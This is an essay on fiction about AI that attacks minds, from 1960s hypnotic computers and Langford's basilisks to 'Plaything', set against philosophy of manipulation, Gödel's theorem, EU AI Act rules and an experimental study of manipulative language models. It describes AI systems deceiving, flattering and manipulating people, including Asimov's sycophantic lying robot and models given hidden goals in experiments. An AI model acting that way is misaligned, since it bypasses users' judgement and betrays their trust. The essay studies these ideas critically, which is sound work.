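# Artificial intelligence that attacks the human mind: its portrayal in fiction, its effect on public belief, and the evidence

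## What these stories claim and how the claims can be tested

Science fiction has a long tradition of stories in which people are harmed by what they see, hear or read. A picture, a broadcast or a conversation with a computer leaves them dead, mad, converted or obedient. The idea is older than the computer. In A. M. Low's serial *Adrift in the Stratosphere* (1934), one of many early cases in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Basilisks*, a Martian broadcast gradually drives its hearers mad, and the remedy is to disable the radio. Later writers made machines the source of the harm. Many people now talk with AI systems every day, and researchers, AI companies and legislators have started asking how far such a system can change what a person believes or does.

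Fictional machines attack the mind in three ways. The most direct is a signal that acts on the brain itself. In David Langford's "Blit" (1988) and related stories, a computer technique produces fractal images that destroy the minds of people who look at them. Ansible's *comp.basilisk FAQ*, a mock list of questions and answers set in the same world, explains that the mind is a kind of computer program, that certain thoughts would crash it, and that the image delivers such a thought through the optic nerves, which cannot block it.

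On the second route, a message spreads through a whole population. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Meme* summarises John Barnes's sequence *The Century Next Door*, in which a "War of the Memes" ends with much of humanity inside a hive mind. Its members are all "running" a meme called Resuna, roughly as a computer runs a program. Cohn, in *Believing in the Disease*, discusses a medical variant in Geoff Ryman's novel *The Child Garden*, where viruses make people cheerful and honest and give them all the same opinions.

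The third route is a relationship in which the machine learns one person's weaknesses. In Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014), a young programmer comes to test the robot Ava, which uses his loneliness and his attraction to it to get him to help it escape.

These claims are separate, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. An image that kills would have to work on anyone's brain. A message that spreads has to still work after being retold by people who may garble it. A machine that exploits one man's loneliness needs time and private knowledge about him, and the same approach might have no effect on his neighbour.

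### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) retells an example by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King that distinguishes persuasion, coercion and manipulation. A doctor wants her patient to take a drug he needs. If she explains what the drug does and he takes it because the explanation convinces him, she has persuaded him. Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by giving them reasons, information or appeals they can weigh. If she threatens him until he gives in, she has coerced him. If she only makes it clear that refusing would upset her, and he takes the drug to stay on good terms with her, Faden, Beauchamp and King call that manipulation.

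Coercion is the easiest of the three to recognise. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) describes it as influence through "irresistible incentives", such as an imminent threat of bodily harm. A mugger who makes his victim choose between money and life, for example, wants the victim to understand the threat.

Manipulation is much harder to define. A working definition is changing what someone believes or does by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness, so that their own judgement is bypassed, as in a guilt trip. This is close to a definition that the philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978, and philosophers have argued about its parts ever since. Another popular definition is hidden influence, which works because the target does not see it. That fits a good deal of advertising, as well as the worry in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026)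 about chatbots that shape a user's judgement without the user realising how. It does not fit a teenager who nags for a new phone, because the parent knows exactly what the teenager is doing and why, and may still give in. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) therefore treats covertness as a decent but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation. *An Elusive Concept* (2025) goes further and suggests that perhaps no definition will ever capture the concept.

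The word "bypassed" also needs care, because it means much more in fiction than in ordinary life. If subliminal advertising or hypnosis worked as films portray them, they would bypass judgement completely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls their power "almost certainly wildly exaggerated", and adds that if manipulation required a complete bypass, none of the ordinary tactics would count, since the victim of a guilt trip still deliberates, though less well. The same entry distinguishes ordinary manipulation from "global" manipulation, the wholesale reprogramming of a person that philosophers imagine in debates about free will. Many of the stories are about global manipulation, while the experiments study something much closer to a guilt trip. A headline that an AI system "can manipulate people" could refer to either kind.

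*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines the terms a little differently. It uses "persuasion" for any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour, and divides this into "rational persuasion", which is benign, and manipulation, which is harmful. The difference is mostly one of terminology, but readers who miss it will misread the results. The paper's more important distinction is between harm through process and harm through outcome. A manipulative attempt is harmful as a process because it tries to get around the target's reasoning, whether or not its outcome is also harmful. A chatbot that tries to guilt-trip a user has therefore done the first kind of harm even if the user ignores it and nothing changes.

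### Memes, memetic attacks and basilisks

A meme is an idea or habit that spreads from person to person by copying. The biologist Richard Dawkins (1976) coined the word in *Memes*, the eleventh chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, to name a unit of cultural transmission. He shortened "mimeme", from a Greek root, so that it would sound a bit like "gene". His examples were tunes, catch-phrases, clothes fashions and ways of making pots. He argued that memes compete for time and room in human brains, and that the successful ones last long and are copied often and accurately. He admitted he was unsure about accuracy, since people nearly always alter an idea as they pass it on.

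Much of what appears in the later fiction is already in one passage of the chapter, where Dawkins quotes his colleague N. K. Humphrey as saying that someone who plants a fertile meme in a mind literally parasitises the brain, as a virus does a cell. Fewer people remember Dawkins's warning, a few pages later, that the purposes of genes and memes are only a metaphor. He later wrote in *The Selfish Meme*, published in Time, that his first thoughts had been more modest than some enthusiasts might wish. He had introduced the word "meme" mainly to show that natural selection could work on things other than DNA.

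A chain letter is a simple everyday example of a meme. It promises luck to people who copy it and misfortune to those who don't, but the recipient can throw it away. Writers of science fiction and fantasy generally remove that choice. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction observes that they amplify a meme's tendency to spread into a compulsion, perhaps an irresistible one. Dawkins's account doesn't require this, since an idea can spread widely even if most people who hear it ignore it.

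A memetic attack is the deliberate release of an idea or message designed to spread and do harm as it does. A pupil carries out a small one by inventing a rumour about a classmate and making it juicy enough that others will repeat it. In Henry Kuttner's "Nothing but Gingerbread Left" (1943), the Allies do it on a national scale with a German ditty so catchy that it cripples the Nazi war effort. A damaging rumour that grew out of an honest misunderstanding is not an attack, even if it spreads just as far and hurts just as much, because the person who started it did not intend harm.

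A basilisk is an image, sound or text that injures or disables the mind of anyone who perceives it. It is named after a mythical reptile whose gaze kills, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes the modern version as "pure information as a Weapon". Nothing in everyday life fully fits the definition. The closest example is probably flashing light, which can trigger a seizure in someone with photosensitive epilepsy but doesn't harm most people. Some writers combine the basilisk, which need not spread, with the meme, which need not injure anyone. The virus in Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash* (1992) crashes the brain through the visual cortex and also passes between people.

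### Who does the attacking

Stories about dangerous machines often blur who, if anyone, meant the harm. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,725 descriptions of AI risks from 74 earlier documents and classifies them partly by whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, and whether the harm was an expected result of pursuing a goal. Combining these two distinctions gives three cases that matter for fiction: a machine that intends the harm, a human who uses a machine to do it, and a computational accident that nobody intended.

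The world of "Blit" contains two of these, an accident and a human attack. The accident is Dr Berryman's experiment at a supercomputer facility, which apparently kills him and most of the staff. Terrorists then get hold of the image and spray it on walls with stencils. The mock FAQ describes no computer with intentions of its own, but people could easily remember it as a story about a computer that kills with pictures.

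Strictly speaking, harm counts as an AI attack only if the machine intends it, because an attack requires an attacker. A machine that a person uses to cause harm is a weapon, and harm that nobody and nothing intends is an accident, like a gas leak or a bridge collapse.

Deciding when a machine intends something is hard. According to *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*'s entry on AI, most science fiction writers would require a machine to be self-aware before calling it an AI at all, so the question hardly comes up in their stories. Researchers use a less demanding definition that doesn't require an inner life. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* cites a proposal that a system has intent if its behaviour can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This definition is meant to separate a systematic pattern of manipulation from a manipulative sentence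 that turns up by chance. It also allows for a case that the older stories rarely consider, in which a system manipulates people without its designers intending it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) concludes that researchers cannot rule out AI systems learning to do this. Such a system might count as intending an attack under the researchers' definition, while the same behaviour would be an accident under the science fiction writers' definition. Observers may not be able to tell which description is right from the outputs alone, and real cases are often mixed. Slattery and colleagues put 21 per cent of the risks they coded into an "other" category, for harms that arise between people and machines or whose cause the original document left unclear.

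Human misuse and accidents still shape the popular image of an AI attack, because the victim experiences them in the same way as a deliberate attack by a machine, and the audience remembers the machine. Legislators also have practical reasons for treating these cases together. The European Union's AI Act bans certain subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* add that the distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, with a plausible causal link between the technique and the harm. *Recital 29* states that the company behind the system need not have intended the harm, although it makes allowance for distortions caused by outside factors the company could not reasonably foresee. This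 is a sensible way to protect people, but it doesn't help judge the claim that machines will attack human minds, because a ban on effects applies whether or not any machine has ever aimed to cause them.

### Five questions for a story or a study

"Powerful" is not much use as a description of an influence. Something that shifts a million opinions by a hair is powerful in one way, and something that ruins a single life is powerful in another. Five questions make a story comparable with a study:

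1. What share of the people exposed does it affect?
2. How strongly does it affect them?
3. How long does the effect last?
4. How much contact does it need?
5. Can the target notice it, and resist it?

Langford's best-known image, the Parrot, scores nearly the maximum on all five. One look kills, and the viewer cannot resist the effect. Only a badly blurred copy is safe to view. Not every basilisk in Langford's fictional world affects everyone, though. The mock FAQ mentions some that are lethal only when seen in a mirror, or only when seen directly, depending on which half of the victim's brain is dominant.

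European regulators have a similar list. *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, gives the considerations for judging whether harm is significant: its severity, its context and cumulative effects, its scale and intensity, the vulnerability of those affected, and its duration and reversibility. Vulnerability is a useful addition to the question of what share of people are affected, because an effect on two people in a hundred means something different if it always falls on those who were already ill rather than on people at random.

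Recital 29 covers techniques that people are not aware of, and also techniques that they notice but cannot resist. The nagging teenager is a mild example of the second kind. A warning label may help against a hidden influence but do very little against one that people already notice.

The answers come from different kinds of evidence, each with its own limits. A story shows what somebody imagined and when, which is good evidence about the history of an idea but not evidence that the idea would work. A survey shows association. If people who watch many films about hostile robots also fear AI more, the films may have frightened them, frightened people may choose such films, or something else may have caused both.

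An experiment can show cause and effect under the conditions it tests. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their belief on a question of public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it with an AI model for at least five exchanges, while a comparison group read information cards that also favored one side. Everyone then gave a final view and faced small tasks, including one with money at stake. In one version, the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics, and in another it had a hidden goal but no such instructions. If the groups' results differ, the conversation is a plausible explanation.

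The design limits what the experiment can show. Its measure of success counts any change of belief or behaviour, whether honest argument or manipulation caused it. The researchers could not ethically cause serious harm, so they studied mild stand-ins for it. Results also differed between countries and between subjects, and the researchers caution against applying a finding from one region to another. An experiment like this gives direct evidence of how strong an effect is after a short conversation, but much less evidence of whether the effect would last a year or what a year of daily conversation would do.

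A case report, such as a doctor's account of one patient or a newspaper's account of one user, shows that something happened. It can document rare, severe harms that no ethics board would let a researcher cause on purpose. It cannot show how often those harms happen, because nobody has counted the people who used the same machine in the same way and were unharmed. It also usually cannot show what would have happened to the person without the machine.

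## Stories of signals that injure or capture many minds

### The hypnotic computers of the 1960s

In two television stories of the 1960s, shown less than a year apart, a computer takes over the minds of a whole community. In the *Doctor Who* serial "The War Machines" (1966), the government is about to link WOTAN, a computer at the top of London's new Post Office Tower, to other computers around the world. WOTAN, which can think for itself, concludes that human beings have gone as far as they can and that machines should run the planet. It controls people with a hypnotic sound, played in its own room or down a telephone line, and its builder, Professor Brett, is among the first people it controls.

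The serial barely explains how the sound works, but it does limit the sound's power. The Doctor hears it over the telephone and shakes it off, then uses hypnosis to free his companion Dodo. The sound can't take London by itself, so WOTAN's slaves have to build armed robots in warehouses. The Doctor captures one and reprograms it to destroy WOTAN, and the surviving slaves recover. WOTAN is an attacker in the strict sense, since it has its own aim and picks victims who will help achieve it.

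The *Star Trek* episode "The Return of the Archons" (1967) has a gentler tyrant, a computer called Landru. A man of the same name programmed it some six thousand years earlier to bring peace to a people at war. Nearly everyone on the planet Beta III is now placid and belongs to "the Body", apart from a scheduled outbreak of rioting called the Festival. Robed Lawgivers take strangers and doubters to a chamber where a machine "absorbs" them. The ship's doctor, McCoy, comes out smiling and soon informs on his friends. The episode is vague about how the computer controls its subjects, and a small underground has escaped its control. Captain Kirk and his first officer, Spock, persuade Landru that a society without creativity is dying, and that the computer is therefore the evil it exists to root out. The contradiction makes it burn out.

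Landru plans and acts, but it does so to carry out its builder's wish for peace and doesn't see its actions as harmful. A message destroys only one mind in the episode, the computer's, but later writers made human minds vulnerable in the same way.

Viewers in the 1960s already had a word for what happened to McCoy, "brainwashing." The American journalist Edward Hunter introduced it to English readers in 1950 while writing about Communist China, and the Korean War made it famous. Captured American airmen confessed to waging germ warfare, and 21 American prisoners refused to go home after the armistice. The best-known story about this fear is Richard Condon's thriller *The Manchurian Candidate* (1959), in which captors turn a soldier into an assassin who obeys when he sees a certain playing card.

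The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton and the psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed people who had been through real brainwashing, and described a process much slower, cruder and less effective than WOTAN's single telephone call. Captors isolated prisoners, exhausted them, subjected them to repeated group criticism and made them confess. This took months of control over the prisoners' whole environment, and few of them kept their new beliefs for long after they got home.

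The other scare of the period, over subliminal advertising, added the idea that a message could influence people quickly. In September 1957 James Vicary, an American market researcher, announced that he had flashed "Eat Popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" at cinema audiences in New Jersey, too briefly for anyone to notice. He claimed that sales of both had risen, popcorn by more than half. The announcement caused an outcry, and the American broadcasters' association barred the technique in 1958.

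Vicary never produced data that anyone could check. In 1958 the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation flashed "Telephone now" hundreds of times during a programme, and calls did not go up. Viewers knew there was a hidden message but not what it was, and some wrote in to say they had felt hungry or thirsty. In 1962 Vicary told the trade paper *Advertising Age* that he had collected too little data to mean anything. By then the claim had spread, and many people still half believe it.

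The dates don't prove that the scriptwriters had either scare in mind. The link with advertising is explicit, however, in J. B. Priestley's novel *The Shapes of Sleep* (1962), which imagines archetypal shapes, for use in advertisements, that force particular emotions on people who see them. Ansible's mock FAQ therefore calls the novel a "remarkable near-miss" for the basilisk.

### From the fatal sight to the crashed mind

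Unlike hypnosis, the basilisk usually doesn't leave its victim alive and useful, and it has a longer history in print. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction traces deadly laughter to an 1830 comic poem by Oliver Wendell Holmes, and the story that kills its readers to Ambrose Bierce's "The Suitable Surroundings" (1889). H. P. Lovecraft moved the unbearable sight out of the supernatural by making his mind-withering beings essentially alien. In A. E. van Vogt's *The War Against the Rull*, drawn from stories of 1940 to 1950, aliens draw "nerve lines", simple patterns that plant hypnotic commands in people who look at them. In Fred Hoyle's *The Black Cloud* (1957), an intelligent gas cloud means no harm when it lets scientists take in its knowledge, but the overload kills them.

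Most of this lineage comes from a single encyclopedia entry by David Langford, who wrote "Blit". He told Liptak, in *Author Spotlight*, that the critic John Clute urged him to write the entry. Langford's authorship doesn't make the titles and dates less reliable, but he was the one who connected the earlier works to his own story.

Computers gave writers a new explanation. A program can stop working when it receives data it can't handle, so perhaps a mind can too. In Piers Anthony's novel *Macroscope* (1969), an alien transmission called the "Destroyer sequence" jams interstellar communication. It begins as a visual lesson in symbolic logic and builds to concepts that wipe out any mind able to follow them. People too slow to follow the lesson are safe, which reverses the usual worry about who is vulnerable. According to Langford's FAQ, the sequence's alien makers deliberately erase the minds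 of eavesdroppers to protect their privacy.

Christopher Cherniak's "The Riddle of the Universe and Its Solution" (1978) is written as an official report on an outbreak of comas. The cause, called the Riddle, is somewhere in a mass of computer data. Anyone who works out which part it is also falls into a coma, so investigators can't isolate it, and the only safe course is to leave the data alone. Nobody made the Riddle as a weapon, and the computer that holds it has no goals. One tentative explanation in the story is that the Riddle is "the Gödel sentence for the human Turing machine".

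In Langford's "Blit" (1988), the fatal thought takes the form of a picture called the Parrot. Robbo, a racist terrorist, stencils it on walls in a mostly Asian neighbourhood, wearing goggles that break up his view to protect him. The police catch him, and four of them die from looking at the stencil. He seems likely to get off with a fine for graffiti, because no law covers "brain hacking" and nobody can examine the evidence and live. In his cell, his memory starts to assemble the Parrot from the fragments he saw through the goggles, and it kills him.

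Extracts from a secret report appear between the scenes and offer two theories of how the images cause harm. The images might be "Gödelian 'spoilers'", programs that the human brain cannot safely run, or they might make the brain produce a poison. The question remains unsettled because the researchers who could answer it keep dying.

In his Ansible essay about the story, *What if ... the human brain could be hacked into?*, Langford says the idea came from Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and from what he had read elsewhere about the flaws of pattern-recognition software. He writes that the two came together in "a blaze of implausibility".

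In one of the sequels, "What Happened at Cambridge IV" (1990), the laboratory's deputy director, who is in love with Dr Berryman, finds him dead in front of the image he created. The deputy director then posts disks of the image to people on a security watchlist, hoping to start a terrorist movement.

The mock FAQ, published in the journal *Nature* in December 1999, is set some years later. Laboratories in California and Massachusetts have found basilisks of their own, and two families of them appear in the Mandelbrot set, a famous fractal. Posting a picture online can carry the death penalty, and the web has returned to plain text.

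*Different Kinds of Darkness* (2000), which Lightspeed reprints, treats defence more interestingly than the other sequels. An activist has broken into a BBC studio and shown the Parrot on live television, killing millions. Some parents now have chips put in their children's optic nerves to black out the streets and anything else that might hold an image. A group of schoolchildren find a weaker image, the Trembler, which only causes convulsions, and dare each other to look at it for longer and longer, with a record of twenty seconds. When somebody pins the Parrot to the school door, the caretaker drops dead, but Jonathan, who has trained on the Trembler, only passes out. His teacher compares the training to vaccination.

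The children's game also harms a new member, Harry, who has a fit because he is borderline epileptic. This scene is the most realistic in any of these stories, and it appeared less than three years after the 1997 *Pokémon* broadcast that sent Japanese children to hospital.

In Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash* (1992), the media tycoon L. Bob Rife tries to control people with a virus. One form spreads through blood and a drug. The other is a bitmap that looks like television static, which agents show to programmers inside a shared virtual world. It works on programmers because years of handling binary code have altered their brains so that they absorb the pattern. Stephenson connects the virus to ancient Sumer, where a primal language could supposedly program people directly until a spoken counter-spell scrambled it and gave rise to the legend of Babel. The heroes use the counter-spell and defensive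 software to stop Rife.

No computer in these stories is hostile. Aliens send the Destroyer, nobody intends the Riddle, human beings spread the Parrot and a tycoon spreads Snow Crash. Computers calculate the image, store it or display it. "Blit" is the story that caught on with other writers. Ansible's list of Langford's online work records echoes of it in novels by Greg Egan, Ken MacLeod and Charles Stross. The thought experiment known as Roko's basilisk borrows the story's name for its weapon, "basilisk", but uses it for something quite different. Matt Wixey's thriller *Basilisk*, which Aron (2025) reviewed for *New Scientist* in *Mind games*, follows an ethical hacker through a puzzle about "cognitohazards", ideas that harm people through exposure.

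### The Gödel sentence for the human Turing machine

Cherniak's phrase sounds like an explanation, and Langford's stories lean on the same mathematics. The argument behind it runs as follows.

1. Take a formal system, S. It has a fixed set of symbols, some starting assumptions (axioms) and rules for deriving new statements, all so explicit that a machine could check any proof. S must be strong enough to do basic arithmetic.
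2. Give every statement and every proof in S a code number. A claim such as "S can prove statement number n" then becomes a claim about numbers, Prov(n), which S can express.
3. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to construct a statement, G, that S itself proves equivalent to "S has no proof of G". In symbols, S ⊢ G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝), where ⌜G⌝ is the code number of G.
4. Suppose S did prove G. A number would code that proof, and S, which can check such things, would also prove Prov(⌜G⌝). But from G it would derive ¬Prov(⌜G⌝), so S would contradict itself.
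5. If S is consistent, then, it has no proof of G. That is just what G states, so G is true. Krajewski (1988), in *Did Gödel prove that we are not machines?*, puts the result in one line: if S is consistent, G is not provable in S, even though G is true.
6. Formal systems correspond to Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a fixed list of simple instructions with unlimited memory. If the human mind is a consistent machine of this kind, it has a G of its own, a true statement of arithmetic that it can never prove.

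Philosophers have mostly used the theorem to explore whether an idealised human mind can do more mathematics than any machine. People standing outside a system seem able to grasp the truths it misses, which raised the prospect of an argument that the mind can (Koellner 2018). Cherniak's story instead treats the mind as a machine with a missing truth, and a person who finds that truth falls into a coma.

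Nothing in the six steps supports the coma, because they show a limit on what S can prove, not damage from something it receives. After failing to prove G, S can still prove everything it could before. G is an ordinary, if very long, statement in the language of S. S can derive consequences from G and even take it on as a new axiom, which gives a slightly stronger system that is still consistent and has a new unprovable sentence of its own. A computer told to search for a proof of G will search forever, but the operator can switch it off and give it another job.

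The teacher in *Different Kinds of Darkness* adds a second theorem, by Alan Turing. He tells his class that for any computer there are problems that "will crash it and stop it dead". Turing's theorem is about predicting whether a program will stop. The proof, as Strange Horizons explains it, supposes that a machine, H, can always correctly predict whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. A second machine, K, uses H, then runs forever if H predicts that the program will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. If H is used to predict what K will do when it runs on itself, either prediction will be wrong, so H cannot exist.

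This rules out a perfect predictor for all programs, but it doesn't produce an input that breaks every computer. The teacher also gets the symptoms backwards, since a program given an impossible problem of this sort typically keeps running, while one that halts has finished its work.

In both theorems, each would-be predictor H has its own K and each system S has its own G, a feature that the stories lose. Langford told Liptak that the idea for the basilisk came from Hofstadter's analogy of a recording that nobody can play because its resonances destroy the record player. In Hofstadter's telling, too, the Tortoise has to make a different record for each record player that the Crab brings home. If brains followed the analogy, a terrorist would need a separate stencil for every passer-by. The phrase "*the* human Turing machine" implies that all of us run on one identical model, so that one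 stencil would work on everyone.

The remaining assumption is that a mind is such a system. Noema's *The Mind Is More Than A Machine* reports that some scientists and philosophers of Gödel's time hoped to show that the brain was a "squishy Turing machine" following strict rules of logic. Gödel's limit would apply to human thinking only if people never contradicted themselves and reasoned by formal rules alone, and experiments in cognitive science count against both.

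Consistency matters here because in a standard formal system a single contradiction lets you prove every statement, so an inconsistent system has no unprovable sentence. People often hold contradictory beliefs without going on to believe everything, so brains don't handle contradictions the way S does.

A defender of the basilisk could drop the appeal to Gödel and still argue that an image might crash the brain. Real software fails mostly because of ordinary programming errors, and evolution may have left some errors in the visual system. This argument rests on Langford's other ingredient, the flaws of pattern recognition. It is better than the argument from Gödel, but it gives much less reason to expect a Parrot. Logic would no longer guarantee that a fatal input exists, so somebody would have to find one, and an error in one brain might be absent from another. Whether images can disturb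 perception, and how badly, has to be tested by experiment. Langford sides with a character in MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* who thinks the idea is an old joke that keeps replicating, and he writes in the Ansible essay that he really does hope she is right.

### Machines that send the signal themselves

More recent screen and game stories bring back the hostile machine of the 1960s and often equip it with the basilisk.

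In the Japanese animated series *Macross Plus* (1994), Sharon Apple is a virtual pop star, a hologram run by a computer. At first, technicians take the emotion in her singing from a human producer, Myung, and adjust the show to the crowd's responses. Then a member of the team installs an illegal chip that makes Sharon self-aware. She has acquired Myung's love for the pilot Isamu along with her emotions, and sets out to give him the excitement he craves. She entrances an entire city with a concert and sends an unmanned fighter to attack him. Her song nearly captures Isamu too, but Myung's voice brings him round and he destroys the computer.

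Sharon intends the trance, much as WOTAN does, though her motive is closer to a stalker's than a conqueror's. Her story also explains the trance better, because she can measure an audience's reactions and change her act from moment to moment, while WOTAN has only one hypnotic noise. The story becomes fantastic only when the crowd goes from enthusiastic to helpless.

The role-playing game *Eclipse Phase* (2009) takes place after a war with the TITANs, military AI systems that improved themselves beyond anyone's control. Their weapons include "basilisk hacks", sights or sounds that can disable or rewrite a mind by exploiting how it processes its senses. The analogy between minds and software is more plausible in this setting, because many characters have moved their minds into artificial brains. An alien virus has infected the TITANs, and the game leaves open how far their aims are their own.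 Characters can resist a hack with a lucky dice roll, which keeps the game playable.

The Admonition, in the first season of *Star Trek: Picard* (2020), is a message on a distant planet that enters the mind of anyone who touches it. A secret order of Romulans, an alien people, sends its recruits to receive it. Some kill themselves immediately. The survivors take the message as a warning that artificial life will bring destruction, and they devote themselves to eradicating it. Late in the season, the message turns out to be an offer from an ancient alliance of artificial beings to help other artificial beings against their organic makers. The alliance may be willing to wipe out organic life, but the madness is a side effect of organic minds receiving a message meant for artificial ones. A viewer who correctly remembers that an AI message drove people insane could still be wrong about its purpose.

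### "Plaything" and the five questions

The *Black Mirror* episode "Plaything" (2025) combines nearly all of these elements. In 1994 Cameron Walker, a lonely games journalist, steals a program containing the Thronglets, small yellow digital creatures whose designer believes they are alive. Cameron raises them at home, takes hallucinogens to understand their language and buys them more and more computing power. He kills an acquaintance who has tortured them for fun. Forty years later he deliberately gets arrested for stealing liquor, and confesses to the killing when the police question him about it. In the interrogation room he draws a symbol and shows it to the security camera, which reads it like a QR code. This gives the Thronglets control of the state's central computer, which they use to send a signal to humanity.

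The plot therefore contains two harmful inputs. The drawing gets past a computer's defences, which is fairly believable, since a camera passes its images to software and software has faults. The signal then does the same to people, and the episode relies on the old comparison between brains and computers without defending it. Cameron says the Thronglets can now merge with human minds without drugs or surgery. He needed both, and the surgery put a socket in the back of his head.

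Two quite different kinds of influence are at work on the human characters, and the five questions separate them.

| Question | The broadcast | Cameron |
|---|---|---|
| What share of those exposed does it affect? | Apparently everyone | One man; his acquaintance saw only a game |
| How strong is it? | Unconsciousness at least | It takes over his life, and he kills for them |
| How long does it last? | The episode ends before we find out | Forty years |
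| How much contact does it need? | One signal | Decades of daily care, drugs and an implant |
| Can the target notice and resist? | Cameron announces it in advance, and this helps nobody | He notices and welcomes it |

Sources differ on how many people the broadcast reaches. Den of Geek's *Black Mirror Season 7 Episode 4 Review* describes a signal into every human brain on the planet, while Netflix Tudum's *Let's Delve into Black Mirror's Ambiguous Ending to 'Plaything'* (2025) reports only that it "appears to have been sent broadly". The detective who was beating Cameron a moment earlier lies unconscious, and Cameron happily reaches out a hand to him, but the episode does not show the detective waking up.

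So the broadcast is a mass neurological effect, meaning that one signal physically changes many brains at once. It scores as high as the Parrot on reach and speed, but its lasting strength is unknown even within the story. Cameron's case scores low on reach and very high on time. The creatures' hold on him depends on his loneliness, his wish to look after something small, and years in which nobody else has much claim on his attention. None of that requires a fault in the visual system. Charlie Brooker, the series' creator, told Netflix Tudum that he was thinking of the parental concern people can feel for something a few pixels high, as they did in the 1990s for the Tamagotchi, a toy digital pet.

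Brooker deliberately left open what the Thronglets want, so it is unclear whether "Plaything" shows an attack. He wanted the ending to be "a tad more ambiguous" about whether viewers took it as good or bad. Lewis Gribben, who plays the young Cameron, thinks his character has enslaved everyone to be peaceful, which is roughly what Landru did to Beta III. Den of Geek's review allows for either an upgrade of humanity or its extinction, and suggests that Cameron may be the plaything of the title. The Thronglets certainly mean to send the signal, and the people on the floor never agreed to it. The Thronglets are attackers like WOTAN if they also mean to kill or enslave, but closer to Landru if they sincerely expect to cure human beings of violence.

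## Stories of machines that persuade, divide or torment

The Thronglets win Cameron over long before they send any signal. Many other stories rely on this slower kind of influence, in which a machine knows a person or a whole public well enough to get its way by talking. The machines range from cruel to kind, and several of the plots work without any mind-altering invention.

### Isaac Asimov's kind liar

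Isaac Asimov's "Liar!", published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in May 1941, is about a robot called Herbie that can read minds. This gives Herbie better information than almost any later machine in fiction. Nobody at its maker, US Robots, knows which slip in manufacture caused the ability, and a few senior staff question Herbie in secret to find out. When the company's robot psychologist, Susan Calvin, brings it scientific textbooks, they bore it. It prefers romantic novels because it finds human feelings more complicated than science.

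Calvin is secretly in love with a younger colleague, Milton Ashe. Herbie tells her that Ashe loves her too, and that the young woman who visited him was only a cousin. The mathematician Peter Bogert wants the director's job, so Herbie tells him that the director, Alfred Lanning, has already resigned and named Bogert as his successor. Calvin starts wearing make-up, and Bogert starts being rude to Lanning. Both believe Herbie because he tells them what they most want to hear, and because a mind reader ought to know. Neither can easily check it without revealing a private hope. The lies last until Ashe tells Calvin about his wedding plans and Bogert tells Lanning that his time as director is over.

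Calvin works out that Herbie lies because of the First Law, which forbids Asimov's robots to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Because Herbie can sense disappointment, it counts disappointment as an injury and lies to prevent it, without looking far enough ahead to see that the truth will hurt more later. In revenge, Calvin tells Herbie that Lanning and Bogert want to know how the fault arose, that learning this from a machine would hurt them, and that not learning it would hurt them too. She repeats the dilemma until Herbie's mind breaks down permanently. As in the Landru story, a message destroys the machine's mind and no human's.

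Researchers now use the word sycophancy for an AI system's tendency to put agreeing with or flattering its user ahead of accuracy, and Herbie is an extreme case. It manipulates people by using their longings to deceive them, but it doesn't attack them, because it means to spare them pain. A real company would have trouble copying only the mind reading, and it may not need to. If it rewarded a system whenever a user went away pleased, the system could drift towards the same behaviour without any information about love affairs or promotions.

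Asimov returned to the well-meaning manipulator in "Satisfaction Guaranteed" (1951). Tony, a household robot being tested in Claire Belmont's home, notices that she thinks little of herself. It redecorates her house, improves her appearance and finally lets the neighbours see it kissing her, so that they will envy her. The plan works, but Claire falls in love with the robot.

### A torturer with five victims

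Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", from the March 1967 issue of *IF*, is about a machine that means to do harm. AM, a military computer built for a third world war, has become conscious and killed everyone except five people, whom it has kept alive underground for 109 years. It hates human beings because they gave it a mind but almost no way to use it.

AM fits its cruelty to what each victim used to be. Benny was a brilliant, handsome scientist, and AM has given him an ape's body and ruined his mind. Gorrister, once a campaigner and conscientious objector, no longer cares about anything. Ted, the narrator, insists that AM has left his own mind alone, then says that the other four have always hated him. Most readers conclude that AM has made him paranoid without his realizing it.

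AM also knows how much hope to leave them. It lets the starving group hunt a gigantic bird with bows and arrows and a water pistol. Later they travel a long way to a store of tinned food but have nothing to open the tins with. This is closer to torture than to persuasion. The victims submit because AM controls their bodies, their food and the weather, and won't let them die. AM uses what it knows about them only to choose how to torment each one.

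Even so, AM doesn't predict everything. In the ice caverns, Ted sees a chance to free the others, and he and Ellen kill them before AM can intervene. Ted then kills Ellen, and AM turns him into a soft, mouthless creature that can't harm itself. The 1995 computer game, which Ellison helped design, tailors the torments much more closely to the victims. Each character enters a separate scenario built from guilt or fear in their past, and the player progresses by making them face it.

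At one point AM appears to the group as a burning bush, and readers have often interpreted it as a vengeful god. It also resembles a jailer or a violent husband, because most of its power comes from its victims' dependence on it.

### Falling for a machine

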